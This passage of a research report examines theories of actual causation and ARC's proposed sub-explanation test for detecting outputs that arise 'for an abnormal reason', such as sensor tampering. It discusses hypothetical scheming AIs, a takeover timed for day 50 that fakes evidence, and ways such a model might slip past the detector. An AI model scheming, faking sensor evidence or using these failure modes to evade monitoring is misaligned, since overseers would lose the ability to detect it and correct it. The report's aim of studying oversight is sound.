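### Default and deviant values

Other accounts label individual values as default or deviant. A variable keeps its default value unless something disturbs it, and any other value is deviant. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) report in *Cause and Norm* that Hall and Hitchcock had each proposed looking for dependence in a "normalized" version of the situation, in which normal alternatives replace some of its abnormal features. For example, a victim's death may not depend on the assassin while a backup stands ready, but it does in the more normal situation without a backup.

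Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, makes the labels "default" and "deviant" part of the causal model. His examples are simple networks of neurons, in which staying dormant is the default and firing is deviant. For him, one event produces another if an unbroken series of deviant values connects them. In preemption, the preempting neuron, the next one and the last all fire, so the first firing produces the last. In a short circuit, the last neuron stays dormant, so nothing produces its state. Gallow's full theory counts more than production as causation, partly so that removing inessential variables doesn't change its verdicts. But he says that no theory of this kind is complete without an independent account of which values are default.

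That gap is hard to fill for an artificial network because its units compute a value on every run, and training could encode "the diamond is safe" as either a high or a low activation. Calling zero the default would be a convention about the code, with no obvious bearing on whether the camera shows what is really there.

### What people count as a cause

Norms affect ordinary causal judgments. In a story that Hitchcock and Knobe discuss, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen when she needs to take a message. On a scale from 1 to 7, people on average rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 5.2 and the same statement about the assistant 2.8.

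One might conclude that breaking a norm always makes someone look more like a cause. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, showed that it depends on the causal structure. They recruited 480 online workers and gave each one version of one of four stories. In one story, Suzy and Billy both enter a room and set off a motion detector. The versions varied whether Billy was supposed to be there, and whether the detector needed two people or only one. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. After excluding people who failed comprehension questions, the researchers had 426 responses. The averages across the four stories were:

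| Causal structure | Billy broke a norm | Billy broke no norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both people needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Either person enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |

A second experiment, with improbable events in place of forbidden ones, gave the same pattern.

Icard and colleagues had predicted the reversal. On their hypothesis, people imagine the candidate cause sometimes absent and sometimes present, and they imagine normal possibilities more often. When they imagine it absent, they check whether it was necessary for the outcome, and when they imagine it present, they check whether it was sufficient. Let p be the chance that they imagine the candidate cause present, and q the same chance for the other factor. The strength of the candidate cause is then

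(1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

If both factors are needed, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is q, so the strength is 1 − p(1 − q), which falls as the cause becomes more normal. If either factor alone is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is p.

We can apply this to a single camera when the diamond is safe and lever 4 is also on, either of which is enough to produce the picture. If p is 0.99 for the safe diamond and 0.01 for the lever, those are also their causal strengths. People who judged this way would credit the diamond almost entirely and overlook the tampering, so their judgments are a poor guide for a detector meant to detect it.

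### Normal conditions drop out

The ranking of worlds does worse on the trusted set. On every trusted input, D is 1, lever 4 is off and the camera shows a diamond. D = 1 is a cause of the picture by the but-for test, but the diamond is missing in its witness world, and that never happens in the trusted set. If we rank worlds by what is usual in that set, the witness world is less normal than the actual one, so the safe diamond counts as a background condition, like oxygen, rather than a cause. On the tampering input, the witness world for lever 4 has the lever in its usual position, so the lever does count as a cause.

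A definition that requires some actual cause on the normal route would then reject the inputs that define that route. We could instead flag any output that has a cause by this standard, but the ranking alone would determine which outputs we flagged, and we would have to supply it beforehand.

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that ordinary judgment favours abnormal causes because this directs people to the best place to intervene. A student who failed a test could truthfully say that she wouldn't have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, but she would do better to think about how much she drank the night before. Similarly, someone repairing a camera wants to hear about the lever. But someone asking whether the picture arose in the usual way also needs to know about the usual way.

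When a machine works properly, many of the causes of what it does are normal. Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, uses a revolver to argue against the proposal that absences are causes only when they are abnormal. In the type he describes, a part called the sear holds back the cocked hammer. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, and the hammer strikes. The gun fires partly because nothing blocks the hammer. This absence is normal, since most guns are uncocked most of the time and the sear is meant to release the hammer when someone pulls the trigger. If normal absences can't be causes, the causal chain from the trigger to the shot has a gap. Treating the safe diamond as mere background leaves the same kind of gap in the causal chain that normally produces the picture.

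### Frequency, permission and proper function

"Normal" can mean frequent, permitted or working as intended. Psychologists have found that all three affect causal judgment, and they can conflict. Icard and colleagues describe a study that reversed the usual habits in the pen story. The assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, and the professors took them all the time against the rules. People still tended to name the professor as the cause, so the rule mattered more than the frequency.

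Proper function affects people's causal judgments even when there is nobody to blame. Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both did, people rated the red wire 4.9 out of 7 as a cause, on average, and the black wire 2.7.

Some invented cases from the vault show how the standards come apart:

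| Case | Frequent? | Permitted? | Picture comes from the diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wall ever built against a robber | No | Yes | Yes |
| Undetected tampering every night | Yes | No | No |
| Technician's authorised test image | No | Yes | No |

Only the last column, a standard of proper function, matches what we want from "for the normal reason". Vaassen's barometer example shows why. A high reading is an instance of proper functioning if high air pressure produced it, but not if the needle is stuck. The reading is the same in both cases, so we have to look at what caused it.

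However, a camera has a known purpose, whereas nobody wrote a specification for the internal parts of a trained predictor. We could say these parts are supposed to track reality because the developers trained the model to do so, but that is the teleological explanation Christiano set aside.

A trusted set provides a standard closer to frequency. Mark Xu told Filan that he often uses "normal reason" to mean the mechanisms that were active during training. The set also reflects one judgment about what is permitted, because somebody decided that its outputs were acceptable. That judgment applies to whole outputs and doesn't label the steps inside the model. If footage from the nightly tampering were included by mistake, tampering would become part of the standard.

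Frequency does give a useful bound on how often a system misbehaves. If a system never misbehaved in a million trusted samples, Xu says, it can't misbehave at a rate much above one in a million on further samples from the same distribution. The bound doesn't apply to a robber unlike any in the training data, because he doesn't come from that distribution.

### The system that waits for day 50

Filan proposed a harder case. A system plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and it checks the date every day. In Xu's version, the developers train the system only up to day 40 and deploy it until day 60.

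To put this into equations, suppose that the takeover would also fake the evidence, so that everything keeps looking fine. Let K be 1 if it is before day 50, N be 1 if the system plays nice, H be 1 if it carries out the hidden takeover, and Y be 1 if everything looks fine:

- N = K
- H = ¬K
- Y = N ∨ H

These are the same equations as in Lee and Bareinboim's light switch example. K is always 1 during training, and K = 1, like the switch, counts as a cause of Y = 1 under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition but not under Lee and Bareinboim's. A ranking based on training days also excludes K = 1 as a cause, because a day on which the check fails is less normal than any training day. An ordinary observer would probably agree and treat the date as a background condition, as people do with oxygen.

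Xu's proposal gives the date a larger role. He imagines someone who reads the system's workings, notices the check and asks why the system never harms anyone. The answer has to include the statement that the check always returned true during training. This statement is a lemma, a step that the rest of the explanation depends on. On day 50 it becomes false, so the system is no longer behaving well for the reason the explanation gave. The detector can flag the change even if nobody knows what the other branch of the plan does.

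A condition that never varied in training is the easiest to leave out of an ordinary list of causes, but a detector has to include it, because the trusted set contains no evidence about what happens when the condition fails.

### When do two instances share a mechanism?

On day 50, the system looks up the date and follows its plan, as it did on day 3, and all the equations stay the same, so one could object that nothing about the system has changed. Xu still flags day 50 because he also requires every condition that was constant in training to keep its value. He concedes that this requirement is strict enough to flag harmless novelties, such as the first input from a new year.

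Standards can be stricter or looser still. If two instances must agree on every internal value to share a mechanism, almost every new image involves a new mechanism. If they only need to fit the description "the system does whatever makes the sensors report a diamond", then building the wall and faking the sensors count as the same mechanism.

Xu hopes that the model's own abstractions will supply a suitable level of detail. He suggests that a model copes with new inputs by applying forms of reasoning it learned in training. If an AI journalist that has never seen a coup describes what its cameras show, this should count as the same mechanism, but if it starts inventing the story, that should count as a new one. Filan was sceptical, and imagined an AI in charge of the army facing the coup, which must think about a problem it has never considered. It might still use the same very general principles,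 but a description that general might also cover a system that had always been waiting for a chance to take over. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection", and admitted elsewhere in the conversation that he didn't really know what he meant by "mechanism".

The difficulty arises for any standard of normality. McDonald points out in *Norms in Actual Causation* that norms apply to types. Statistics describe patterns across many cases, rules govern kinds of behaviour, and a proper function belongs to a kind of device. Before we can call a particular event normal, we have to decide what type of event it is. A trusted set doesn't determine the type, because the same thousand inputs can be sorted into types in many ways.

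In the five-lever model, we could say, for example, that a new output shares the trusted mechanism if D, both sensors, and levers 4 and 5 all have their trusted values, whatever happened earlier. The wall input then passes and the tampering input fails. This works because someone has already decided which parts of the model may differ from the trusted case and which may not. Finding that division is much of the problem in a real network.

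### Does the standard depend on the observer?

McDonald objects to theories that make norms part of causation itself. Intuitively, whether one event caused another doesn't depend on how anyone thinks or talks, but many norms are human conventions. Norms can also conflict, since an event can be common but immoral, or common in one reference class and rare in another. If we pick one set of norms as the right one, our interests will influence the choice. If we make causation relative to norms instead, it still depends partly on us.

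The vault illustrates the problem with reference classes. A missing diamond never occurs in the trusted set, so the ranking made the safe diamond a background condition. But in an example Xu gives elsewhere, the diamond is present in only half of the training cases. If the standard is all of those cases, a missing diamond is normal and the safe diamond is again a cause of the picture, even though the predictor and the input are the same.

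*Graded Causation and Defaults* largely accepts this dependence. Once someone has chosen suitable variables, the equations are objective. The paper argues that actual causation is the wrong place to look for further objectivity, because people use it to assign responsibility after the fact. The choice of norms is still open to criticism. For example, a lawyer who relied on a norm in court could be challenged on it. Halpern and Hitchcock add that defaults are hard to justify because "normality" can refer to moral duties, social conventions, typical examples or statistics, all of which affect causal judgments.

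McDonald prefers a view she calls causal relativism, on which one event causes another relative to a range of alternative possibilities. Once the range is fixed, whether the first event caused the second doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Norms influence only which range people have in mind. The assistant's taking a pen did cause the receptionist's problem, relative to the possibility that the assistant left the pen and the professor still took one, but people tend not to consider that possibility.

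Another way to avoid relying on norms is to require better models. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer proposed that a model must include enough events to capture the essential structure of a situation, and McDonald makes this more precise by requiring certain intermediate variables. An extra variable helps in the example of the king's coffee. Let P be 1 if there is poison, B be 1 if there is antidote, and M be 1 if the antidote neutralises poison. Then M = P ∧ B, and the king survives if ¬P ∨ M. The actual values are P = 0, B = 1 and M = 0. If we add poison and hold M at 0, the king dies, so the absence of poison is a cause by itself under the modified definition. Removing the antidote makes no difference while there is no poison, so the model gives the intuitive answer that the antidote is not a cause, without using any ranking.

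Adding intermediate variables doesn't give us a standard for the vault. The models of the standby device and the recorded feed already include those variables, so we can tell which route produced the picture, but we still have to say which route is acceptable.

For that purpose, McDonald's relativism is a better model than a theory with norms built into it. Engineers can choose the trusted set, the variables and the level of detail before they test a new output. Whether the output matches is then a question of fact. Two teams that chose differently might still disagree about the same output, even if neither miscalculated.

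## Can parts of an explanation be removed to test whether the normal reason applies?

Engineers who rely on a trusted set still have to decide which parts of the model may behave differently on a new input. In 2022 ARC proposed a test that uses the trusted set to make much of this decision. We explain the model's behaviour on the trusted set, remove parts of the explanation that are barely needed to explain that behaviour, and check whether the rest still explains the new output. If it doesn't, the output may have arisen for an abnormal reason.

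### Explanations as heuristic arguments

ARC's explanations are heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by working through a computation and making default assumptions where exact reasoning would be too hard. The usual default is that two quantities are independent until the argument includes a reason to think otherwise. In an example that Xu gave Filan, a camera and a scale each report a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If the reports were independent, both sensors would report a diamond in a quarter of the cases, but both do so in half. To account for the difference, the argument has to include the fact that a real diamond sets off both sensors.

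Heuristic arguments share features with proofs and with ordinary interpretability research, in which people try to understand networks by studying their parts. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explains that heuristic arguments are formal objects, like proofs, so people can use one without understanding all of it. Unlike proofs, they don't have to be certain, so a short heuristic argument may exist where no short proof does.

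*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses such arguments to separate two reasons for the same output. A small circuit takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs 1 when the larger of a and b equals the larger of b and c. This usually happens because b is at least as large as both a and c, but it also happens whenever a = c. If a and c are rarely equal, an argument that covers only the usual reason gets the circuit's average output almost right, but it doesn't predict the output of 1 when a = 5, b = 2 and c = 5.

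### The test with one sensor

Suppose π explains why the model often predicts a safe-looking diamond. π may include tampering even if no trusted example involves any, because tampering could still have some probability in the situations from which the examples came. ARC doesn't assume that anyone can tell which parts of π are bad. The test has four steps:

1. Find an explanation π of the behaviour on the trusted set.
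2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of the behaviour due to bad mechanisms.
3. Consider the sub-explanations of π, each of which keeps some of its mechanisms and ignores the others. Admit every one that still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set.
4. For a new input x, find the admitted sub-explanation that explains the least of the output. The amount it explains is the score of x, and a low score makes the output suspect.

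If e(π′, x) is the fraction of the output on x that π′ explains, then

score(x) = min e(π′, x), over all admitted π′ ⊆ π

The bad mechanisms together account for less than ε, so the sub-explanation that omits exactly these mechanisms is always admitted. An output that arose only through bad mechanisms therefore scores 0, even though nobody has identified those mechanisms.

In the simplest case, the diamond can look safe for several reasons that never occur together. Suppose that nobody tried to steal it in 92% of the trusted cases where it looks safe, guards stopped a thief in 7.9%, and someone tampered with the camera in 0.1%. The scores depend on ε:

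| ε | Admitted sets of reasons | Score if nobody tried | Score if guards stopped a thief | Score if someone tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | All three; all but tampering | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | Every set that includes "nobody tried" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The test works as intended with ε at 1%. At 0.05%, tampering is too common to leave out, so the test doesn't flag it. At 10%, we can leave out the guards as well, so the test flags an honest defence. When reasons never overlap, we can leave one out exactly when its share is at most ε. The test then simply flags rare mechanisms, and it catches bad ones only if they are rarer than the good ones.

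### A billion small reasons

Good mechanisms can be rare too. ARC imagines that ε is one in a billion and that the diamond's steady appearance has a billion equally important causes, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. Whichever type makes the diamond look safe in a given case, we can leave it out and still explain enough of the trusted behaviour. Every ordinary output therefore scores 0, and the test flags it.

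ARC considers such false alarms manageable. One remedy is to use a smaller ε, which requires a cleaner trusted set. Another is to ask the AI for many plans at once, with the various reasons the diamond looks safe occurring in about their usual proportions. An explanation that omits a billionth of the reasons would then leave only about a billionth of the plans unexplained, but it would leave a batch of tampering plans entirely unexplained.

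ARC also warns that removing mechanisms has to resemble dropping terms from a sum. If "whatever happens on this particular input" counted as a mechanism, we could always drop it, and every output would score 0.

### Two sensors

The test gives a worse kind of false alarm when the AI has to do something new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted set, then "a defence stops the robber" explains none of the behaviour there. We can therefore remove it from the explanation, just as we can remove tampering, so the test also flags the wall that stops a robber. ARC doubts that this can be fixed with one sensor, because "the normal reason" for the sensor's reading could be any point on the causal path that leads to it.

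With two sensors, we can look for the earliest point where their causal histories meet, which should be the diamond itself. This is how ARC hopes to let the diamond be safe for any reason while requiring the sensors to report it for the normal one. A sub-explanation must now meet two conditions:

- On the trusted set, it explains at least 1 − ε of the cases in which both sensors report a diamond.
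- On the new input, it explains the camera's report and the scale's report, each taken separately.

The score is the least that any such sub-explanation explains of the joint report, meaning that both sensors report a diamond.

A heuristic argument can explain each sensor's report without explaining both together. This seems impossible, and Xu admitted to Filan that the idea sounds absurd, but a heuristic argument need not draw every logical consequence of its steps. "Noise set off the camera" and "noise set off the scale" can be two steps, and the inference that both sensors are on can be a third, which we may remove.

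Suppose the diamond is in the vault on half of the trusted days, and each of the two sensors has an independent fault that makes it report a diamond on one day in a thousand. Both faults occur together on one day in a million, so they explain only about one in a million of the joint reports. Xu suggests explaining 99.9% of the behaviour, so ε, the share that can be left unexplained, is 0.1%. We can therefore remove the double fault from the explanation, but not the diamond, which explains nearly all of the joint reports.

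If we treat levers 4 and 5 as ways to set off these faults, the explanation of the five-lever vault has the following parts:

| Mechanism | Can we remove it without losing more than ε on the trusted set? |
|---|---|
| Nobody disturbs the diamond, so it is safe | No |
| A wall stops the robber, so the diamond is safe | Yes |
| A safe diamond sets off the camera, the scale and hence both together | No |
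| Lever 4 or a fault sets off the camera | Yes |
| Lever 5 or a fault sets off the scale | Yes |
| The last two happen at once, so both sensors are on | Yes |

When the wall stops the robber and levers 4 and 5 are off, only the safe diamond can explain either sensor, and the diamond is safe only because of the wall. The second condition therefore requires us to keep the wall. The trusted set already requires us to keep the step from a safe diamond to both sensors, so every admitted sub-explanation explains the joint report, and the wall passes with a score of 1.

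When levers 4 and 5 are on and the diamond is gone, we keep the two mechanisms by which the levers set off their sensors and remove the inference that both are on. The remaining parts explain each report but not the joint report, so the test gives tampering a score of 0.

Filan objected that tampering also has a common cause, since the AI wants both sensors to report a diamond. Xu replied that wanting something doesn't make it happen, so an explanation must also describe how the AI manipulated each sensor, though he found this area confusing. In ARC's diagram, one robber tampers with both sensors, so the robber is a common cause. We can still remove the link through the robber, because it explains almost none of the joint reports in the trusted set.

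The trusted set therefore has to be clean, and Xu wasn't sure how to guarantee this. One of his ideas was to start with an untrained policy, which could not hack every sensor, and check whether later policies make diamonds appear for the same reason.

### Removing a mechanism and holding a witness fixed

We test a cause with a witness by changing the candidate cause and holding other variables fixed. To remove a mechanism, we usually leave the input unchanged, delete a step from the argument and check whether the remaining steps still predict the outcome. This is closer to Mackie's account as Strevens reads it, where we also delete a condition instead of supposing it false.

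Changing variables and deleting inferences give different results on the tampering input. The output is Y = C ∧ S, so no change to the levers, the diamond or the sensors can make Y equal 0 while both sensors are on. We would have to break the AND gate. But if we delete the inference that combines the two sensor reports, the argument still predicts each report without predicting that both sensors are on.

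Removing a mechanism sometimes means setting a variable. In the comments on ARC's 2022 post, Christiano discusses a model that decides on each input whether to tell the truth, and always chooses to in training. A sub-explanation can replace this decision with its average on the trusted set, which is "tell the truth", and still explain the model's behaviour there. If the model later decides to lie, the sub-explanation no longer explains what the model says.

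ARC's test holds the variable at its usual value in the trusted set, whereas a witness under the modified definition holds it at its value in the present case. The trusted set therefore gives ARC's test a standard of normality that a witness lacks.

### All five levers on

Suppose the robber comes when all five levers are on. The wall keeps the diamond safe, and levers 4 and 5 also set off the sensors. On this input, the joint causes under the modified definition combine parts of both routes. The result of ARC's test, derived below, is original to this report.

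The sub-explanation only has to explain each sensor separately, and levers 4 and 5 are enough for that. We can therefore remove the wall, which explains nothing on the trusted set, and the inference from the two levers to the joint report. What remains explains the camera and the scale but not both together, so the score is 0 and the test flags a diamond that is safe. ARC argued that any sub-explanation that explains both sensors must include the defence, but this holds only if the sensors have no other source.

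The same reasoning gives the scores for other settings:

| Input | Is the diamond safe? | Can we remove its reason for being safe? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robber, all levers off | Yes | No, the trusted set requires it | 1 |
| No robber, levers 4 and 5 on | Yes | No, the trusted set requires it | 1 |
| Robber, levers 1 to 3 on | Yes | No, both sensors require it | 1 |
| Robber, levers 1 to 4 on | Yes | No, the scale requires it | 1 |
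| Robber, all levers on | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Robber, levers 4 and 5 on | No | Does not apply | 0 |

Two of these inputs have complete routes from both the diamond and the tampering. The test passes the one without a robber and flags the one with a robber, although they differ only in why the diamond is safe, which the two-sensor test was supposed to ignore. By contrast, each of the four definitions of "for the normal reason" considered earlier either accepts both inputs or rejects both.

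Xu told Filan that it doesn't really matter if the extra levers are on. He was right if he meant that the diamond is safe anyway. But he may have meant that the test would still accept the plan, which doesn't follow from the test as he and ARC described it.

We might repair the test by requiring a sub-explanation to keep every mechanism that was enough to set off a sensor on the new input, instead of just one for each sensor. With all five levers on, we would then have to keep the wall, and the plan would pass. Tampering alone would still fail, because we could remove the inference from levers 4 and 5 to the joint report. But the repaired test would need a theory of actual causation, such as the NESS test, to decide which mechanisms were enough on a particular occasion.

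An AI choosing plans can avoid this false alarm by leaving levers 4 and 5 off. But if the robber has turned them on, the AI may be unable to find a plan that passes.

### Could the explanation cover unsafe cases too?

Ramana Kumar objected in the comments on ARC's post that π might explain the predictions on both safe and unsafe inputs. A person would explain the predictions by saying there is a diamond, the cameras work and the predictor models the world much as people do. But π describes circuits. The circuits it describes as object permanence might only resemble object permanence on the trusted set. Or the predictor may have an alien concept of a diamond that people would reject if they understood it. In either case, π could still explain the picture when the human explanation was no longer true.

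Christiano replied that this is harmless as long as some other sub-explanation covers the trusted set but not the new input, since the test uses the lowest score. He asked for a concrete case that explained what had happened in the vault and how the same circuits could produce both the ordinary picture and the fake one. He couldn't find one himself, and tentatively believed that no such case can occur. He was less worried about inputs on which the predictor is simply wrong, because developers can train it on the new data.

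His reply works only if π can be divided between the two cases. If one circuit processes a real diamond and a replica in exactly the same way, there is nothing to remove, and the replica passes. One possible answer is that such a predictor doesn't know the difference, so there is no hidden knowledge to find. Kumar criticised a similar argument in another comment. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies. If "knows" just means that the usual explanation doesn't apply, no counterexample is possible, so Kumar called the approach unfalsifiable.

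Christiano disagreed, because researchers can look for a model that intuitively distinguishes two mechanisms even though no heuristic argument separates them. Once they have a working method, they can also test it on deliberate sensor tampering or on backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model). These answers are fair, but they depend on a formal definition of explanation. It is a separate question whether there is always an efficient way to tell two mechanisms apart.

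Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried about a regress: if one AI inspects another's reasons, a third might have to inspect the inspector. Christiano answered that no second AI has to judge what is weird. The method searches for an explanation and then for a sub-explanation, and proposed solutions are easy to check in both searches.

An incomplete search could still miss anomalies. We flag an output only if we find a sub-explanation that fails to explain it, and an explanation with N removable parts has 2ᴺ sub-explanations.

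### New but harmless events

David Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and explains his scepticism about its plans in a series of posts that begins with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. In one of his examples, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, which were never in the trusted set, to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this as the normal reason for the diamond being there and still exclude tampering. His colleagues agreed that such events would cause false alarms but expected them to be rarer than he did, since he thought even a new type of drill might be enough to cause one.

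The two-sensor test is designed for this kind of case. If the battle doesn't interfere with the sensors, it should pass the test just as the wall does, because nothing else explains the sensors' reports. But the sub-explanation can keep "the AI's swarm saves the diamond" only if π contains that mechanism, and an explanation of a trusted set without robbers need not include it. ARC's version assumes that π includes the defence anyway. The test therefore requires an explanation of what the model could do, as well as what it did on the trusted set.

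Harmless changes to the sensors are harder to accommodate. Filan asked about an AI that keeps the people who watch the cameras healthy or helps them concentrate, which might change how the sensors' reports are correlated. Xu suggested making such changes gradually. Engineers could use five trusted cameras to confirm that all is well while they add a sixth and collect a new trusted set that includes it. He also described a simpler policy of flagging every new mechanism, inspecting it and adding it to an approved list if it is harmless. That policy works only if the world changes slowly enough for people to keep up.

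An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi listed false positives among the objections that worried him most.

### A schemer whose reason never changes

A schemer is a model that behaves well only until it can gain more by doing otherwise. Matolcsi shares Filan's worry that a schemer's betrayal could count as happening for the usual reason, since the schemer has always done whatever would bring it the most power in the long run. He doubts that there must be a definition of "the usual reason" narrow enough to exclude the betrayal without flagging too many harmless events.

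ARC hopes to detect a schemer's betrayal by looking at what makes its answers vary. In training, they vary with the schemer's beliefs about the world while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After deployment, they vary with its strategy. On this view, "it does whatever brings it power" may correctly explain both behaviours, but the test still catches the schemer. It uses the lowest score, so a more detailed sub-explanation that covers only the honest behaviour is enough to flag the betrayal.

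The test's result also depends on which parts we remove. Consider the system that behaves well until day 50 and then carries out a takeover that leaves everything looking fine. If we replace its date check with the usual answer, "before day 50", we still predict that everything will look fine, so this sub-explanation doesn't expose the takeover. If we keep the date check and remove the takeover branch, we no longer predict that everything will look fine on day 50, so the test flags the output.

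Matolcsi adds that a schemer may already have committed small, invisible acts of subversion during training. If these acts account for more than ε of the trusted behaviour, we can't remove them from the explanation, and later acts of the same kind will pass the test.

Dividing π into finer parts makes it easier to separate the schemer's betrayal from good behaviour. But it also produces more small mechanisms that we can drop, and dropping them can cause false alarms, as in the case of the billion reasons.

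### Half-finished tampering

ARC's later proposal for handling new events, as Matolcsi describes it, relies on tampering being fragile. If the AI carries out only half of its plan to protect the diamond, a robber may steal it, but the sensors will all show that it is gone. Half-finished tampering may instead leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. So we could delete parts of a plan in different combinations and reject the plan if any combination makes the sensor readings conflict.

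In the five-lever vault, deleting lever 1 from the plan that builds the wall leaves no wall and no diamond, and the sensors agree. Deleting lever 4 from the plan that uses levers 4 and 5 turns off the camera but not the scale, so the sensors disagree. With all five levers on, deleting levers 1 and 4 has the same effect, so this method rejects that plan too. It also rejects the plan that uses levers 1 to 4, a case of partial tampering that the two-sensor test missed, because without lever 1 the camera still reports a diamond and the scale does not.

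Matolcsi calls the idea clever but has several doubts about it:

- The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions. He expects that an efficient search could deal with this.
- An AI that hires people to tamper, or builds another AI to do it, may have no half-finished version of its plan. Either the helpers do the whole job or they do nothing.
- A robber may tamper too. If an honest AI protects every camera and we delete half of its actions, the robber can fake the unprotected cameras, and we would reject the honest plan.

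When he wrote, no one had proposed a solution to the last problem. For the hired helpers, he thought ARC would delete parts of the explanation, such as the statement that the helpers will fake one particular camera, instead of deleting physical actions. But he never understood how this would work for an honest plan, whose explanation may include the statement that gravity is constant. He didn't know whether the predicted picture would become incoherent without that statement. He also saw little connection between this proposal and heuristic arguments, and suspected that ARC had added it after realising that the original test fails on new events.

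### ARC's work on explanations in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 ARC has concentrated on finding explanations rather than removing parts of them. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), gives one motive for a change. The visitor found the problem of eliciting latent knowledge philosophically sensible but had trouble thinking of concrete experiments on current models.

*Competing with sampling* sets out ARC's new direction, which has a more measurable goal. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. According to ARC's matching sampling principle, an algorithm given a suitable explanation of the network can do at least as well in the same computing time by reasoning from the network's structure. The algorithm must not assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose a rough argument puts the average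 output at 0, and the algorithm then checks a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and finds that the network outputs 1 on each. The estimate should rise only to 100/2ⁿ, unless the explanation gives a reason to expect 1 on other inputs.

This restriction also matters for the sub-explanation test, because if "it has always looked safe so far" counted as an explanation, it would contain no mechanisms to remove.

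By the end of 2025, ARC had an algorithm that competes with sampling on some random mathematical problems, such as estimating the size of the region where random half-spaces overlap. By 2026, it had one for simple neural networks with random weights. ARC researcher Mike Winer writes in his overview of ARC's research that this algorithm estimates statistics of the activations layer by layer. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for these networks. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that an explanation has to capture.

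ARC has also changed its view of what an explanation should cover. In 2025 it expected to accept some facts about a computation without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. This risked forcing it to accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely computational, and to learn only facts about the outside world from data. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation of about the same size that helps answer many kinds of questions about the network.

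Such an explanation might include the idle mechanisms that the two-sensor test needs, like a defence the model has never used. But with a trillion parameters, the explanation could also have a vast number of tiny parts. We could remove any one of them without losing more than ε, so the problem of the billion reasons would return.

Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as an optional part of the plan, mostly set aside for now. "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work," he writes, and he doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Christiano, in *Returning to ARC*, puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. If the plan fails, he thinks there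 is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

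## Can actual causes be found inside a neural network?

We can apply a definition of actual causation to a neural network without first finding the kind of explanation ARC is looking for. The network supplies the equations and the values, but someone has to choose the variables, decide which alternative values to try and search for a witness. Several groups published search algorithms in 2026, but they tested them on the inputs to networks or on separate causal models, not on a trained network's internal components.

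### Choosing the variables

The variables could be single neurons, whole layers or something in between, such as the attention heads that most language models use to move information between positions in the text. Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes the activations as a mixture of learned features, and treat each feature as a variable.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a trade-off between these choices. Small units are easier to interpret, but information seldom has to pass through any one of them. If two neurons are two layers apart, each neuron in the layer between them provides a separate path. The full vector of activations at the end of a layer is a bottleneck, but it is hard to interpret. In the models of the vault, the normal route passes through a single variable, D, but Mueller sees no reason to expect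 such bottlenecks among neurons, heads or learned features.

Without bottlenecks, we can't safely trace a route one link at a time. Mueller uses an example from Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Lewis's account requires only a chain of dependence, so the boulder counts as a cause of the survival. Similarly, one component of a network may affect a second component that affects the output, even though changing the first doesn't change the output.

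But if we keep only the components that affect the output, we can lose the early part of a route. Mueller gives a case from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list with "4". Marks and colleagues had traced this behaviour to a learned feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing in their diagram led into that feature. Mueller reran their method with the feature's activation as the outcome and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The rerun also found features that respond to numbers in citations, which may reflect the test data more than how the model counts.

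### Choosing the alternative values

The Halpern-Pearl definitions require that some alternative value of a cause would change the outcome. A switch has only one alternative position, but a neuron's activation can be almost any number. If we allowed every number, most neurons with a path to the output would probably meet this requirement, because a large enough activation can disrupt almost any prediction. Which neurons count as causes therefore depends heavily on the range of values we allow.

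Researchers commonly replace an activation with zero, with its average over ordinary text, or with its value on another input. Mueller illustrates the last method with a model that should continue "The manager" with "is". We run the model on "The managers", copy one component's activation into the run on "The manager", and measure how far the model's output shifts from "is" towards "are". Mueller considers zero a poor choice unless it is the component's default value, as it is for features from a sparse autoencoder.

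To show that D is a cause in the vault example, we would need to copy values from runs in which the model represents the diamond as gone, such as ordinary thefts that the camera shows. Copying values from other trusted inputs would not work, because the diamond is safe on all of them and we would replace one representation of a safe diamond with another.

### When one component covers for another

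Mueller also argues that the usual experiments systematically miss redundant causes. These experiments apply the but-for test by removing one component at a time, and the test fails to detect a cause when another component would produce the same output in its absence.

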